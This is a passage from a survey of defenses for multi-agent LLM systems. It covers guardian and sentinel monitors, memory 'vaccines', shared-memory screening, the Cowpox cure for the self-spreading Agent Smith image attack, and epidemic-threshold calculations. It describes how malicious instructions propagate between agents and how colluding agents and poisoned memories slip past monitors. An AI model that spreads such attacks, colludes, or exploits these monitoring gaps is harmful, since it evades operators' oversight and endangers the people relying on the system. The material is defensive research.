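The coding tests probably had four or five agents each, and ORBIT's task-allocation scenarios have up to about ten. Hagag and colleagues say their runs lasted at most 15 turns, although the coding task's settings allow each agent up to 100. These networks are small and the jobs short compared with a project on which Cursor ran hundreds of agents.

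The attacks also followed fixed templates and didn't adapt to the defense. Hagag and colleagues say this probably makes the defenses look better than they are. The fall from 72% to 12% is therefore best read as the result against one attack, and a determined attacker might do better.

As with STAR, the monitor's accuracy on a single item shouldn't depend on the size of the network. But it would still miss combined actions, and a larger team has more agents that could collude.

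### Sentinel Agents: monitoring as a separate layer

Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue against relying on every agent to watch for attacks itself, for two reasons. When agents come from different companies, each developer would have to build its own protection, and the quality would vary. Each agent also sees only part of the conversation, so it can't recognize an attack that is visible only across several agents.

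One proposal is to have separate Sentinel Agents watch the conversation and report to a Coordinator, which can change the rules or isolate an agent. A Sentinel can sit next to one agent, act as a gateway for every message, or listen to a copy of all the traffic. A Sentinel that listens sees the most and adds no delay, but it can't stop a message before other agents read it.

Gosmar and Dahl built a listener for three agents that plan a trip. They then tested its detectors on 1,000 artificial messages, half of them attacks:

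| Detector | Attacks caught (of 500) | Harmless messages flagged (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Four keyword rules | 130 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 419 | 57 |
| Gemma 4 12B, rules and behavior check | 419 | 84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 217 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B, rules and behavior check | 276 | 58 |

Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, caught 84% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 11%. Adding the rules produced 27 more false alarms and no new detections, so combining detectors made this Sentinel worse. The rules did help Qwen3 8B, which was much more cautious.

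Much of the gap between the two models came from their scoring scales. Gosmar and Dahl used half of the messages to choose a lower threshold for Qwen3 and tested it on the other half. The share of attacks Qwen3 caught rose from 40% to 69%, while its false positive rate rose only from 1.6% to 4.1%. An operator who replaces the model behind a guardian should recalibrate the threshold, since ORBIT's default of 0.5 may be a poor choice for a judge other than GPT-5 Nano.

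A language model wrote the test's attacks, which may make them easier for another language model to recognize than real attacks. But the harmless messages included difficult cases, such as people quoting an attack to discuss it, which makes that part of the test harder than real use. Attacks made up half the messages, and 88% of Gemma's alarms were correct. That share would be far lower in a network where attacks are rare.

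Speed is another limit. Gemma took 9.47 seconds per message on a laptop, which is acceptable for a listener but too slow for a gateway that holds up every message.

The prototype's behavior check looks for patterns across several messages, such as sudden bursts or repeated questions. In a separate test, it caught 40 of 50 hostile conversations, but it also flagged 25 of 50 harmless ones, including every conversation in which someone had a good reason to repeat a question.

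Gosmar and Dahl didn't test collusion or other attacks that spread across several agents. One of their main arguments for a separate layer is that it can catch such attacks, so that part of their case is still unproven. ORBIT's guardian was also separate from the agents it watched, and it missed the colluding pair because it never compared their logs. A Sentinel that monitors every agent could fail in the same way if it judges each agent in isolation.

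*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) combines checks on individual agents with written rules for the whole system. Each role has a charter that defines its purpose, the tools it can use and the kinds of message it can send or receive. A separate list specifies which agents may contact each other. Ordinary code enforces whatever it can, such as permitted contacts and message formats, and a language model judges the content.

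MAS-Guard cut overall ASR by 71.5% to 86.3% across six benchmarks, depending on the model behind the agents. This total combines many kinds of attack, so it doesn't measure how well the system handles collusion. The design has a practical advantage for large networks because eighty coders with the same job could share one charter.

### guardscope: how many actions a control checks at all

A guardian can only judge the actions that reach it. In ORBIT, the framework passes every message and tool call to the guardian, but in real systems some may not reach it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measured such gaps for security controls on single agents.

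Toyoda and colleagues identified 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight ways to set up a system's controls, including one with no control. They ran the same 15 test actions in each setup. A sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, recorded what happened, and the researchers compared this with the control's own records.

One setup combined permission checks in the agent's software with a gateway for tool traffic. It checked seven of the 15 actions and missed the rest. A control in the kernel also checked seven.

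The kernel control checked seven of the eight actions that the other setup had missed, but none of the seven that setup had checked. A system with both should therefore check 14 of the 15, though Toyoda and colleagues didn't run that combination. Software checks can use information about what a tool call is for, while the kernel has access only to low-level operations, such as a program opening a file.

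The test actions weren't a sample of agents' real work, so seven out of 15 doesn't mean that these controls check 47% of what agents normally do. The test actions covered only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the other 11 come from analyzing the designs. A control can also check a harmful action and still allow it.

Toyoda and colleagues argue that the same analysis applies to networks, because an operator can put a control on every agent. That seems right for each agent's actions. But a network can contain agents from several companies, and its operator may not be able to install a kernel control on someone else's computer. For such agents, MAS-Guard checks only the messages they exchange with the rest of the system.

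### Giving one team member responsibility for safety

A guardian approves or blocks a team's actions from outside the team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tried giving this job to one of the team's own agents. The study tested whether a team would be as careful about safety as one agent working alone. The teams had no attacker, and all the agents were Claude models working toward the same goal.

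For the two software tasks, each team had nine agents: a manager and eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. The test data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

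With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and at most 5 with the remaining two. Coders in a team were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they did notice that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it, because the fault was outside their part of the work.

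Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways to close the gap. The table shows how many points each added to the safety score, averaged over the five models. For the second task, news recommendation, the safety score is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

| Change to the team | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
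| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any file. On the sepsis task, having a safety lead closed the gap on average, though less reliably with two of the models. On the recommender, a lead alone made almost no difference, and the best results came from combining a lead with the manager's written safety requirements.

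Group chat helped with some models but not others. Peer review among agents didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety also failed to close the gap on the sepsis task, and one agent with a clear duty to safety did better than eight that shared it.

The same broad pattern appeared when teams of eleven and twelve agents wrote consulting proposals. With Claude Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's, and adding a safety document as well raised it further.

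A safety lead examines the finished program, not just each agent's actions as ORBIT's monitor and guardian do. It might therefore find a flaw that two colluding agents create together, but no one has tested this. A compromised safety lead would also be dangerous, since it can change every file.

The lead in the software tests had to understand the work of only seven other coders. In a network of eighty, a single lead might be unable to test everything, so an operator would probably need several. If each lead covered only its own group, a problem between two groups could again be nobody's responsibility.

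## Memory vaccination: a seven-agent experiment and what longer chains would do to it

Memory vaccination gives each agent an invented memory of having handled a malicious message safely. Unlike a guardian agent, it works before an attack starts. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and tested it in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents.

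### The laboratory experiment

One agent managed the laboratory and another operated its robot. The other five specialized in scientific literature, modeling, equipment design, chemical safety and data analysis. All seven could message one another and run code.

After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of the five specialists, chosen at random. It asked for an explosive chemical mixture and told the agent to tell the others. The attacker didn't control this agent outright, so the agent could refuse. In one undefended run, the instruction passed from the safety specialist to the modeler, then to the manager, and then to the robot operator, which started the reaction.

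The researchers excluded the manager as a target because of its authority, and the robot operator because it would probably obey the instruction at once without spreading it. A real attacker would have good reason to start with either, so the results may overstate the laboratory's safety.

Peigné and colleagues compared four defenses, each applied to all seven agents:

- A passive vaccine is a false memory of refusing. In one example, a message orders the agent to flood the laboratory to test the drains, and the agent ignores it.
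- An active vaccine is a false memory of refusing and warning others. In one example, the manager asks for the microscopes to be sent to an outside address. The agent suspects that someone has hijacked the manager and alerts a colleague.
- Passive instructions are a few lines in the agent's standing prompt that tell it to watch for attempts to override its rules.
- Active instructions also tell it to warn the other agents.

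None of these mentions explosions, so the agents had to apply a general lesson to a new case.

For each model and defense, the researchers used 12 malicious instructions three times each, which makes 36 runs. Robustness is the share of runs that didn't end in an explosion. A separate test measured cooperation. Thirty agents, each with a history of seven messages, received six unusual but harmless requests, such as studying how industrial solvents affect aquatic life. Cooperation is the share of requests they accepted. Each cell gives robustness, then cooperation:

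| Model | No defense | Passive instructions | Active instructions | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.1% / 91.7% | 72.2% / 80.0% | 66.7% / 87.8% | 94.4% / 97.2% | 80.6% / 95.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1% / 64.4% | 100% / 29.4% | 100% / 42.8% | 94.4% / 63.9% | 91.7% / 62.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 80.6% / 97.8% | 94.4% / 68.3% | 91.7% / 74.4% | 77.8% / 96.7% | 97.2% / 97.2% |
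| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 80.6% / 91.7% | 100% / 26.1% | 100% / 16.7% | 100% / 91.7% | 94.4% / 92.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% / 92.2% | 69.4% / 63.9% | 80.6% / 77.8% | 50.0% / 91.1% | 86.1% / 90.6% |
| Average | 76.7% / 87.1% | 87.2% / 52.3% | 87.8% / 60.7% | 83.3% / 87.5% | 90.0% / 87.6% |

Across all five models, 42 of 180 runs without a defense ended in an explosion, compared with 30 with the passive vaccine, 22 with active instructions and 18 with the active vaccine. The active vaccine's effect is too large to attribute to chance, but the passive vaccine's might be due to chance. The difference between the active vaccine and active instructions is too small to mean much.

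The results also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With GPT-4o-mini, the passive vaccine had no effect, while the active one cut explosions from 18 to 5. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, explosions rose from 5 to 7 under the active vaccine, and to 10 and 12 under the two kinds of instructions. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to test a vaccine on the model that will use it.

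### Which defenses reduced cooperation

In their survey, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report only the vaccine results. Robustness rises from 76.7% to 83.3% with the passive vaccine and 90.0% with the active one, while cooperation stays near 87% throughout. But according to the abstract of the original paper, the defenses "tend to decrease collaboration capability".

Both accounts come from the same data. The table shows that the loss of cooperation comes almost entirely from the instructions. With the August version of GPT-4o, active instructions cut cooperation from 91.7% to 16.7%, while the largest loss from a vaccine with any model was 1.6 points. The abstract groups all four defenses together, but Peigné and colleagues say later in the paper that vaccines don't reduce cooperation for most models.

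(The published cooperation averages don't exactly match the five rows. They probably include a sixth model, because the conference version by Peigné and colleagues mentions six, and the stated total of 5,400 trials also requires six.)

The difference may arise because a general order to be alert leaves the agent to decide what counts as suspicious, and many of the harmless requests sound alarming. A vaccine gives the agent a concrete example of something clearly suspicious. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, and accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation. Peigné and colleagues didn't measure whether vaccinated agents made as much progress on the chemistry.

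These models are all from 2024 or earlier, and instructions may work better with newer ones. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that spread because each agent that adopts them passes them on. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions made them almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to write messages that would get past it. But Peigné and colleagues' instructions also stopped attacks well, and their drawback appeared only in the harmless requests that agents refused.

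### From one agent to a chain

A cooperation rate of 87% describes one agent and one request. In a larger network, a request may have to pass through several agents, and any of them can refuse it. If each accepts it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it survives h hops is:

P(survives) = pʰ

At 87% per agent, a harmless request survives seven hops 38% of the time. The published averages give:

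| Defense | One hop | Three hops | Seven hops | Twenty hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 66% | 38% | 6% |
| Active vaccine | 87.6% | 67% | 40% | 7% |
| Active instructions | 60.7% | 22% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| Passive instructions | 52.3% | 14% | 1% | under 0.01% |

The choice between a vaccine and instructions therefore matters far more in a long chain. Even without a defense, most of these requests would fail to get through seven agents. Ordinary requests should get through much more often, since Peigné and colleagues deliberately chose unusual ones, and a real sender could explain the request and try again.

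The number of hops depends more on topology than on size. Crossing a chain of 80 agents takes 79 hops, but in a hierarchy where each agent directs ten others, three hops reach a thousand workers.

The same formula applies to malicious instructions, but here a low survival rate is better. Let q be the chance that an agent accepts the instruction and passes it on. If a vaccine lowered q from 0.8 to 0.6, the instruction's chance of surviving seven hops would fall from 21% to 3%. Robustness can't be used to estimate 1 − q, because it describes whole runs, in which an instruction could reach the robot operator by several routes.

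A single chain also makes the attack look weaker than it is, because an infected agent can write to several others. If it writes to d new agents, the expected number of infected agents after h hops is:

(d × q)ʰ

If each agent has three contacts, lowering q, the chance that the attack spreads to a given contact, from 0.8 to 0.6 only slows the spread, because each compromised agent still compromises 1.8 others on average. The attack dies out on average only if q is below one third. In a complete graph of 80 agents, where each agent has 79 contacts, q would have to be below 1/79, or about 1.3%. Multiplying q by the number of contacts overestimates the total spread once agents start receiving the same message twice, but it describes the early spread reasonably well. A vaccine that contains an attack in a sparse network could therefore fail in a dense one, even if each agent behaves the same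 way.

Papadopoulos and colleagues give the same threshold, and their experiments partly support using one value of q for every hop. In chains of agents that met in pairs and kept only their files afterward, the infection rate fell slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. The error bars understate the uncertainty at later hops because they leave out the uncertainty from earlier ones.

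### Why agents that share a model may fail together

The calculation assumes that one agent's decision reveals nothing about the next agent's, which is doubtful when all the agents run on the same model. Suppose a model always accepts five of the six harmless requests and always refuses the sixth. Its cooperation rate is 83%, so if the agents' decisions were independent, a request would survive seven hops 28% of the time. But 83% of requests would survive any number of hops, because every agent would make the same decision about a given request.

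Differences between models have a similar effect. At the undefended cooperation rates in the table, a request would survive seven hops 86% of the time in a network running only the May version of GPT-4o, and 5% of the time in one running only GPT-4 Turbo. The survival rate averages 51% across five such networks, one for each model. Calculating it from the average cooperation rate instead would give 39%.

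Wrongly assuming that agents respond independently to malicious instructions is dangerous because it understates how often an attack spreads. If each agent independently has a 30% chance of accepting an attack, the attack gets through seven agents 0.02% of the time. If instead 30% of attack wordings persuade every copy of the model and the rest persuade none, it gets through 30% of the time. An attacker who can test several wordings in advance could then choose one that works.

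In recent measurements, the spread of harmful content varied widely by model. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports, for four models, how often harmful content that had reached one assistant went on to reach at least one more. All the assistants in a run used the same model. The estimated rate per hop was 71% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At those rates, the chance of the content continuing through seven further hops would be 9% for Luna and 87% for DeepSeek. These rates aren't values of q, because content could reach the next assistant through any of several readers.

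More capable models aren't always safer. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to messages that spread well among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku.

Real agents fall between full independence and identical behavior. They have different jobs and memories, and in the laboratory they reworded the malicious instruction as they passed it on, so later agents read a different text. But giving every agent the same vaccine probably makes their mistakes more alike, because an attack that gets past it once will likely get past it again. To counter this, an operator could vary the models or the vaccines. Even a few resistant agents might then break most chains in a sparse network, but in a dense one the attack could go around them.

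### What grows with the network

Vaccinating agents doesn't require a separate model to check each message. A network of 80 agents needs 80 invented memories, one per agent, whereas a guardian that reads every message in a complete graph of that size would have to watch 6,320 channels. Each agent that joins later also needs a vaccine.

The vaccine still adds tokens every time an agent runs, because the model reads it along with the rest of the agent's memory. Suppose it takes 250 tokens, roughly the length of the published examples, and an agent handles one message per call, as in the laboratory. If every channel carries one message per round, 80 agents with three outgoing links each read 60,000 extra tokens per round. In a complete graph they read 1.58 million. The number of extra tokens read grows in proportion to the number of messages, even though the memory needed to store the vaccine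 grows only with the number of agents.

A long job may also weaken the protection. The vaccine is the agent's first memory, so an agent that drops or summarizes old records when its memory fills up could lose the vaccine. Agents in dense networks receive more messages, so their memory would fill up sooner. Peigné and colleagues measured cooperation after only seven messages and didn't test whether a vaccine still works after several hundred.

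Active vaccines add network traffic. The amount is small in the published example, where the agent warns one colleague. But if every agent that hears of an attack warns all its contacts once, the number of warnings equals the number of edges. A single alarm, true or false, would then produce 240 warnings in the sparse network of 80 agents and 6,320 in the complete graph.

Warnings can also spread part of the attack. In one run with active vaccines, a specialist believed the malicious message and told the manager that terrorists had taken over the laboratory. The manager didn't follow the dangerous instruction, but it warned a colleague that someone had reported the emergency. That colleague then sent a similar warning back to the specialist that had raised the alarm. The vaccine prevented the explosion, but the false claim still spread. In a larger network, that spread might be enough for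 an attacker who only wanted to interrupt the work.

### A formal definition of an agent vaccine

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, use the word "vaccine" more broadly. They define an agent vaccine by four parts:

W = (Vₜ, M, θ, λ)

Vₜ is the attack or pattern of behavior the vaccine targets, M is the type of mechanism, θ is its content, and λ is its scope, which can be one agent, a group or every agent. When an agent encounters something that matches the target, the vaccine lets it pass, blocks it, quarantines it or raises an alert.

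A vaccine's mechanism can be non-parametric or parametric. A non-parametric vaccine, such as those of Peigné and colleagues, works through rules, prompts or memories and leaves the model unchanged. A parametric vaccine changes the model's weights or internal activity, for instance through a small trained add-on. Shen and colleagues argue that non-parametric vaccines are easy to inspect and remove, but that a long context or a clever prompt can defeat them. Parametric vaccines should resist such attacks better, but they take more engineering and may fit the known attacks too closely. They would also remove the need to process a stored memory on every call.

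The laboratory vaccines fit this definition only loosely. They have no precise target, since their value lies in protecting against attacks unlike the one in the false memory. The active vaccine also combines two responses, blocking and alerting, while the definition includes only one. Shen and colleagues' framework is conceptual, so it can't show which type works better. It includes a useful measure, the "Autoimmunity Rate", which is how often a defense intervenes when nothing is wrong. The two sets of instructions in the laboratory did very badly on that measure.

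### Controlling what enters shared memory

Attackers can also add false memories. When agents share a memory store, a false record can reach an agent that never exchanged a message with the attacker, so cutting message channels may not help. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier defenses against such attacks. Without a defense, 68.8% of honest agents' final answers drew on a poisoned memory and failed the task when the agents ran on Gemma 4 31B and had to choose actions in apps. The figure was 69.4% with G-Safeguard and 68.9% with INFA-Guard. Both defenses did help when the agents ran on a Qwen model.

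MAPLE-Guard checks a memory at four points: when an agent writes it, when an agent retrieves it, when it moves from private to shared memory, and when another agent wants to reuse it. The first three checks use a risk score, which is a weighted sum of eight signals between 0 and 1:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₈r₈

The memory's origin and sharing history make up 44% of the weight. Other signals include claims that the memory is already verified and phrases that tell the reader which answer to choose. The system blocks retrieval at a score of 0.48 and sharing at 0.34. A record that scores 0.40 can therefore stay in one agent's private memory but can't enter the shared store, where it could mislead many agents.

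In the main tests, three of eight agents were attackers. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, MAPLE-Guard cut the share of honest agents' answers that used a poisoned memory and failed from 51.4% to 0.3% on exam questions, and from 38.2% to 0.9% on questions about long chat histories. In a separate test, removing the check on sharing did the most damage, raising this share from 0.9% to 14.5%. Without an attack, MAPLE-Guard changed the share of tasks solved by between −1.5 and +7.0 percentage points.

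MAPLE-Guard helped much less in larger networks. With the same share of attackers, it cut the failure rate from 26.5% to 23.2% in a 30-agent network and from 24.3% to 21.8% in a 50-agent one. Size may not be the only reason, because the guard also did little in some tests with eight agents. On commonsense questions with Gemma 4 31B, for example, it cut the rate only from 28.7% to 21.8%. Even so, Xiong and colleagues are generous in saying that the guard "still reduces" the damage in the larger test.

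The score comes from fixed rules, so it needs no extra model calls, which is an advantage in a large network. But the system also adjusts its trust in each memory according to whether the agents' answers were right. In the tests, it checked them against an answer key, which a company would rarely have for its agents' real work. Without this feedback, the failure rate in one set of tests rose from 0.1% to 16.3%.

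*Share-Borne AI Virus* also tests a simpler check, a small classifier that reads an agent's list of memories and judges whether any entry gives the agent instructions. It flagged all 104 infected lists and none of 104 ordinary ones, but it also flagged all 24 lists that contained legitimate instructions, such as a user's rule to confirm the total before ordering.

Changing the question solved most of this problem. When the classifier was asked whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user, it flagged only 4 of the 24 legitimate lists and still caught all 104 infected ones. It was much worse at catching false beliefs that came without instructions, flagging only one list in five with the original question. In the speed-of-sound example, it would probably let an agent store the claim that sound travels faster in air.

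Screening could also interfere with vaccination. A vaccine is a memory that someone other than the user planted, and it quotes a malicious order in full, so a classifier might well flag it. An operator using both defenses would then have to exempt vaccines, and an attacker could try to disguise a harmful memory as one.

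## Cowpox and other cures that spread between agents

An operator who uses memory vaccines has to place one in every agent. Cowpox starts a cure in a few agents and relies on ordinary conversation to spread it to the rest. Agent Smith, the attack it targets, spreads the same way.

### How Agent Smith spreads

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described an attack that needs to enter only one agent. Each agent keeps an album of pictures it has recently seen. In every round, the agents pair up at random, one as questioner and the other as answerer. The questioner picks a picture from its album and sends it with a question, and the answerer saves the picture in its own album. The attacker puts a harmful picture into one album. The agents' search systems select this picture over almost any other, so an infected agent keeps sending it on, and agents that look at it produce harmful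 text.

Suppose one agent is infected at first, and every infected agent passes the picture to one new agent per round. The number of infected agents doubles each round, reaching 2ᵗ after t rounds. The picture therefore reaches a thousand agents in about 10 rounds (2¹⁰ = 1,024) and a million in about 20 (2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 million). A network a thousand times larger takes only about ten more rounds, because the time grows with the logarithm of the number of agents.

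Doubling is an idealization. Let i be the share of infected agents, β the chance that an infected questioner infects a clean answerer, and γ the chance that an infected agent loses the picture in a given round. Gu and colleagues' equation is:

i(t+1) = i(t) + ½βi(t)[1 − i(t)] − γi(t)

The ½ is there because only half the agents are questioners, and the term in square brackets is the share of agents that are still clean. Even with β = 1 and γ = 0, the number of infected agents grows by at most half per round, so a thousandfold increase takes about 17 rounds. (Gu and colleagues give 14, because they treat the rounds as continuous time.)

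Agents recover when newer pictures push the harmful one out of the album. If β is greater than 2γ, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β, which is 75% when β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. Otherwise, the infection dies out. By Gu and colleagues' test, a defense must slow the spread or speed up recovery until β ≤ 2γ. Shorter memories help. In one test with 256 agents, cutting the album from ten pictures to two lowered the infected share in round 16 from 78% to 54%.

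In the largest simulation, nearly all of the million agents were producing the harmful text after 27 to 31 rounds. The simulation began with the picture in 1,024 albums to save computation, although a caption in the paper describes a single starting agent. Starting from one agent would have added about 17 rounds.

Other simplifications matter more. Any agent could meet any other, unlike in a chain or a tree, and the agents chatted about pictures instead of working on a task. They also all ran LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023. Adding a second model gave little protection, though. When half of 256 agents ran it, a picture designed for both models still reached almost all of the agents.

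### Cowpox: a cure that agents pass on

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, assume that the defender controls only a few agents, which is realistic when most of the others belong to someone else. The defense works in four steps:

1. A Cowpox agent chats normally, and a language model checks its answers for harmful content.
2. If the check finds some, the agent produces a cure, which is a harmless picture that search systems score slightly higher than the harmful one.
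3. The agent replaces the harmful picture in its own album with the cure and sends the cure on in later chats.
4. An agent that holds both pictures now picks the cure, so it stops spreading the attack and starts spreading the cure.

In a published example, an agent called Mary received the harmful picture in round 3 and began passing it on in round 4. Mary received the cure in round 25 and by round 26 was spreading it instead of the picture.

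The transmission model has three groups: infected agents (i), cured agents (c), and agents with neither picture (s = 1 − i − c). When a questioner from one group meets an answerer from another, the answerer may switch:

- β: an infected agent infects an agent with neither picture
- δ: a cured agent cures an agent with neither picture
- ε: a cured agent cures an infected one
- η: an infected agent reinfects a cured one

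The shares change by these amounts in each round:

change in i = ½(βis + ηic − εic)

change in c = ½(δcs + εic − ηic)

Wu and colleagues prove that the infection dies out if ε > η, that is, if the cure displaces the harmful picture more often than the reverse. The proof assumes a very large network in which at least one agent already has the cure. It also assumes that agents never forget a picture and that the cure works equally well on infected and clean agents (δ = ε). The change in c then simplifies to ½c[ε(1 − c) − ηi]. Since i can't exceed 1 − c, this is positive whenever ε > η, so the cured share rises until it reaches 100%.

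β has no role in this condition, so the cure wins in the end however fast the attack spreads. But the proof puts no limit on how many agents the attack infects first. Suppose β, δ and ε are all 0.8 and η is 0.3, with 40% of agents infected and 10% cured. In the next round the cured share rises to 13%, but the infected share also rises, to 47%.

The experiments went the same way. Wu and colleagues ran 128 LLaVA agents, four of them with Cowpox, for 64 rounds. These are the ranges over four versions of the attack and two ways of making the cure:

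| Share of agents | No defense | Cowpox |
|---|---|---|
| Infected in the worst round | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| Infected in round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |
| Infected at least once by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |

Cowpox nearly eliminated the infection by round 50, but most agents had already caught it by then. That may be acceptable if the harm is an offensive sentence in a chat, but not if each infected agent can leak a password or delete a file. Adding more Cowpox agents helped, and with 16 of them the share of agents infected in the worst round fell to about 40%.

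The checker doesn't have to be very accurate, because an agent that misses a picture usually sees it again and gets another chance to catch it. With one check per answer, Wu and colleagues report 84.7% accuracy, 2.8% false positives and 12.5% false negatives. These figures add up to 100%, so the two error figures are probably shares of all the answers tested, in which case the true error rates would be higher.

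In one test, the attacker obtained the cure and, at round 65, released a new picture designed to outrank it. This caused a second, much smaller wave. Wu and colleagues argue that the defender has the easier task, because a cure only has to rank highly, while a harmful picture also has to cause harm.

### Cowpox in larger networks

When Wu and colleagues increased the network from 128 to 512 agents but kept four Cowpox agents, the infection peak came later and was higher. A simple calculation suggests this happened because the attack infected more agents before it reached a Cowpox agent. With random pairing, the attack reaches agents in random order, so on average it infects about a fifth of the network before reaching the first of the four. That is about 25 agents out of 128, but about 100 out of 512. The cure starts from a single agent in both cases, so in the larger network it begins much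 further behind the attack.

If the defender instead controlled 3% of agents at every network size, the attack would reach one of them after about 30 infections. In a network of 10,000, those infections would be 0.3% of the agents, but the defender would need 300 Cowpox agents. Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Cleaning each agent separately

Ma, Yang and Zhang object in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) that a shared cure makes agents more alike. If every agent keeps choosing the same cure, one dominant picture replaces another. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their Cowpox agents tended to settle on one or two cures, which could make conversations monotonous.

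Ma, Yang and Zhang measure variety by the entropy of the pictures that agents choose:

E = −Σ P(picture) ln P(picture)

The entropy E is ln 4, or 1.39, if four agents choose four different pictures, and 0 if they all choose the same one. Over 64 rounds, the total entropy with Cowpox was 41% to 60% of that in a clean network, compared with 27% to 29% without a defense. The total includes the early rounds, when the harmful picture was dominant, so the attack caused part of the loss with Cowpox.

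The evidence that the agents' answers became alike is weaker. In the same LLaVA tests, the average spread of meanings in the conversations was 0.47 to 0.58 with Cowpox and 0.51 in a clean network. The conversations drifted from their usual topics but on average stayed about as varied as those in the clean network.

Ma, Yang and Zhang propose an alternative, foresight-guided local purification (FLP), which doesn't use a shared cure. Before an agent talks to anyone, it simulates conversations with itself under four personas. A clean agent should choose different pictures and talk about different things as the persona changes. If both the pictures and the text vary too little, FLP treats the agent as infected.

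FLP then looks for the harmful picture. If the simulated conversations change suddenly, which suggests a recent infection, it deletes the newest picture and chat record. Otherwise, it splits the album in half, tests each half the same way, and keeps splitting the suspicious parts until at most three pictures remain, which it deletes.

With FLP, in networks of 128 LLaVA agents with four infected at the start, the harmful picture affected at most seven agents (5.47%) over 64 rounds. In most settings, FLP removed every copy before the first conversation. With Cowpox, the attack usually reached nearly all the agents at some point. The comparison gives FLP an advantage, because it runs on every agent and needs access to each one's album and chat history, while Cowpox ran on 3% of agents. FLP also preserved variety better, although with one model other than LLaVA, the network's total entropy still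 fell to 54% of the clean network's.

A separate test of the diagnosis used 800 agents. FLP found 88% to 100% of the infected agents and wrongly flagged 5.7% to 7.1% of the clean ones. Ma, Yang and Zhang say that 70% of the agents were infected, but their precision and accuracy figures fit 30%. In another test, with 1,000 agents, the cleaning step removed 97.7% of the harmful pictures but kept only 80.6% of the harmless ones, so an agent flagged by mistake loses part of its memory.

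FLP examines each agent by itself, so these two tests are closer to 800 and 1,000 separate trials than to tests of large networks. As with STAR, examining agents separately should also keep FLP's accuracy steady as a network grows. Its main drawback is that simulating conversations roughly doubles the running time. FLP also relies on infected agents behaving repetitively, and Ma, Yang and Zhang didn't test it on attacks that use only text.

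### The epidemic threshold

In epidemiology, the reproduction number R₀ is the average number of others that one infected individual infects while everyone else is still susceptible. An outbreak can grow only if R₀ is above 1. The d × q in the memory-vaccine calculation is a simple case of R₀. In Gu and colleagues' model, an infected agent infects up to β/2 others per round and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so R₀ is β/(2γ). Their condition β ≤ 2γ is the same as R₀ ≤ 1.

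If a share v of agents is immune, only 1 − v of an infected agent's contacts can catch the infection. The outbreak shrinks when R₀(1 − v) < 1, or:

v > 1 − 1/R₀

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, derive an equivalent condition for networks in which every node has about the same number of links. A vaccine that protects only a share e of the agents that receive it has to reach more of them:

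v > (1 − 1/R₀)/e

If e is smaller than 1 − 1/R₀, the required share is over 100%, so the outbreak can grow even if every agent has the vaccine.

*AgentWorm* (2026), a study of a self-spreading attack, assumes that each agent contacts five others per cycle. The attack succeeded 40% of the time against the most resistant model, so one infected agent would infect 5 × 0.40 = 2 others. If we take this as R₀, half the agents have to be immune to stop the spread. With a vaccine that works in 80% of agents, the operator has to vaccinate 62.5% of the network, or 50 of 80 agents. Against the least resistant model, the attack succeeded 84% of the time, so R₀ is 4.2 and the operator has to vaccinate 77 of the 80.

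These R₀ values count only one cycle of infection, so they are too low if agents stay infected for longer. *AgentWorm* also models a network whose operator detects and cleans 5% of infected agents per cycle. An infection lasts about 20 cycles in that network, and R₀ is between 21 and 32. At least 95% of agents would have to be immune, which an 80% effective vaccine can't achieve. If the operator cleans half of the infected agents per cycle, the same formula gives an R₀ of 1.6 to 2.4, and the required immune share falls to between 37% and 58%, which the same vaccine could achieve.

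On a message board that every agent reads, R₀ rises with the number of agents, as it does in a complete graph. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) calculates that even the most resistant model it considers passes the threshold on such a forum once there are more than ten agents. If each reader has a 10% chance of becoming infected and passing the content on, R₀ is 7.9 with 80 agents and 29.9 with 300. The share of agents that must be immune to stop the spread rises from 87% to 97%.

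### Why immunizing hubs works better

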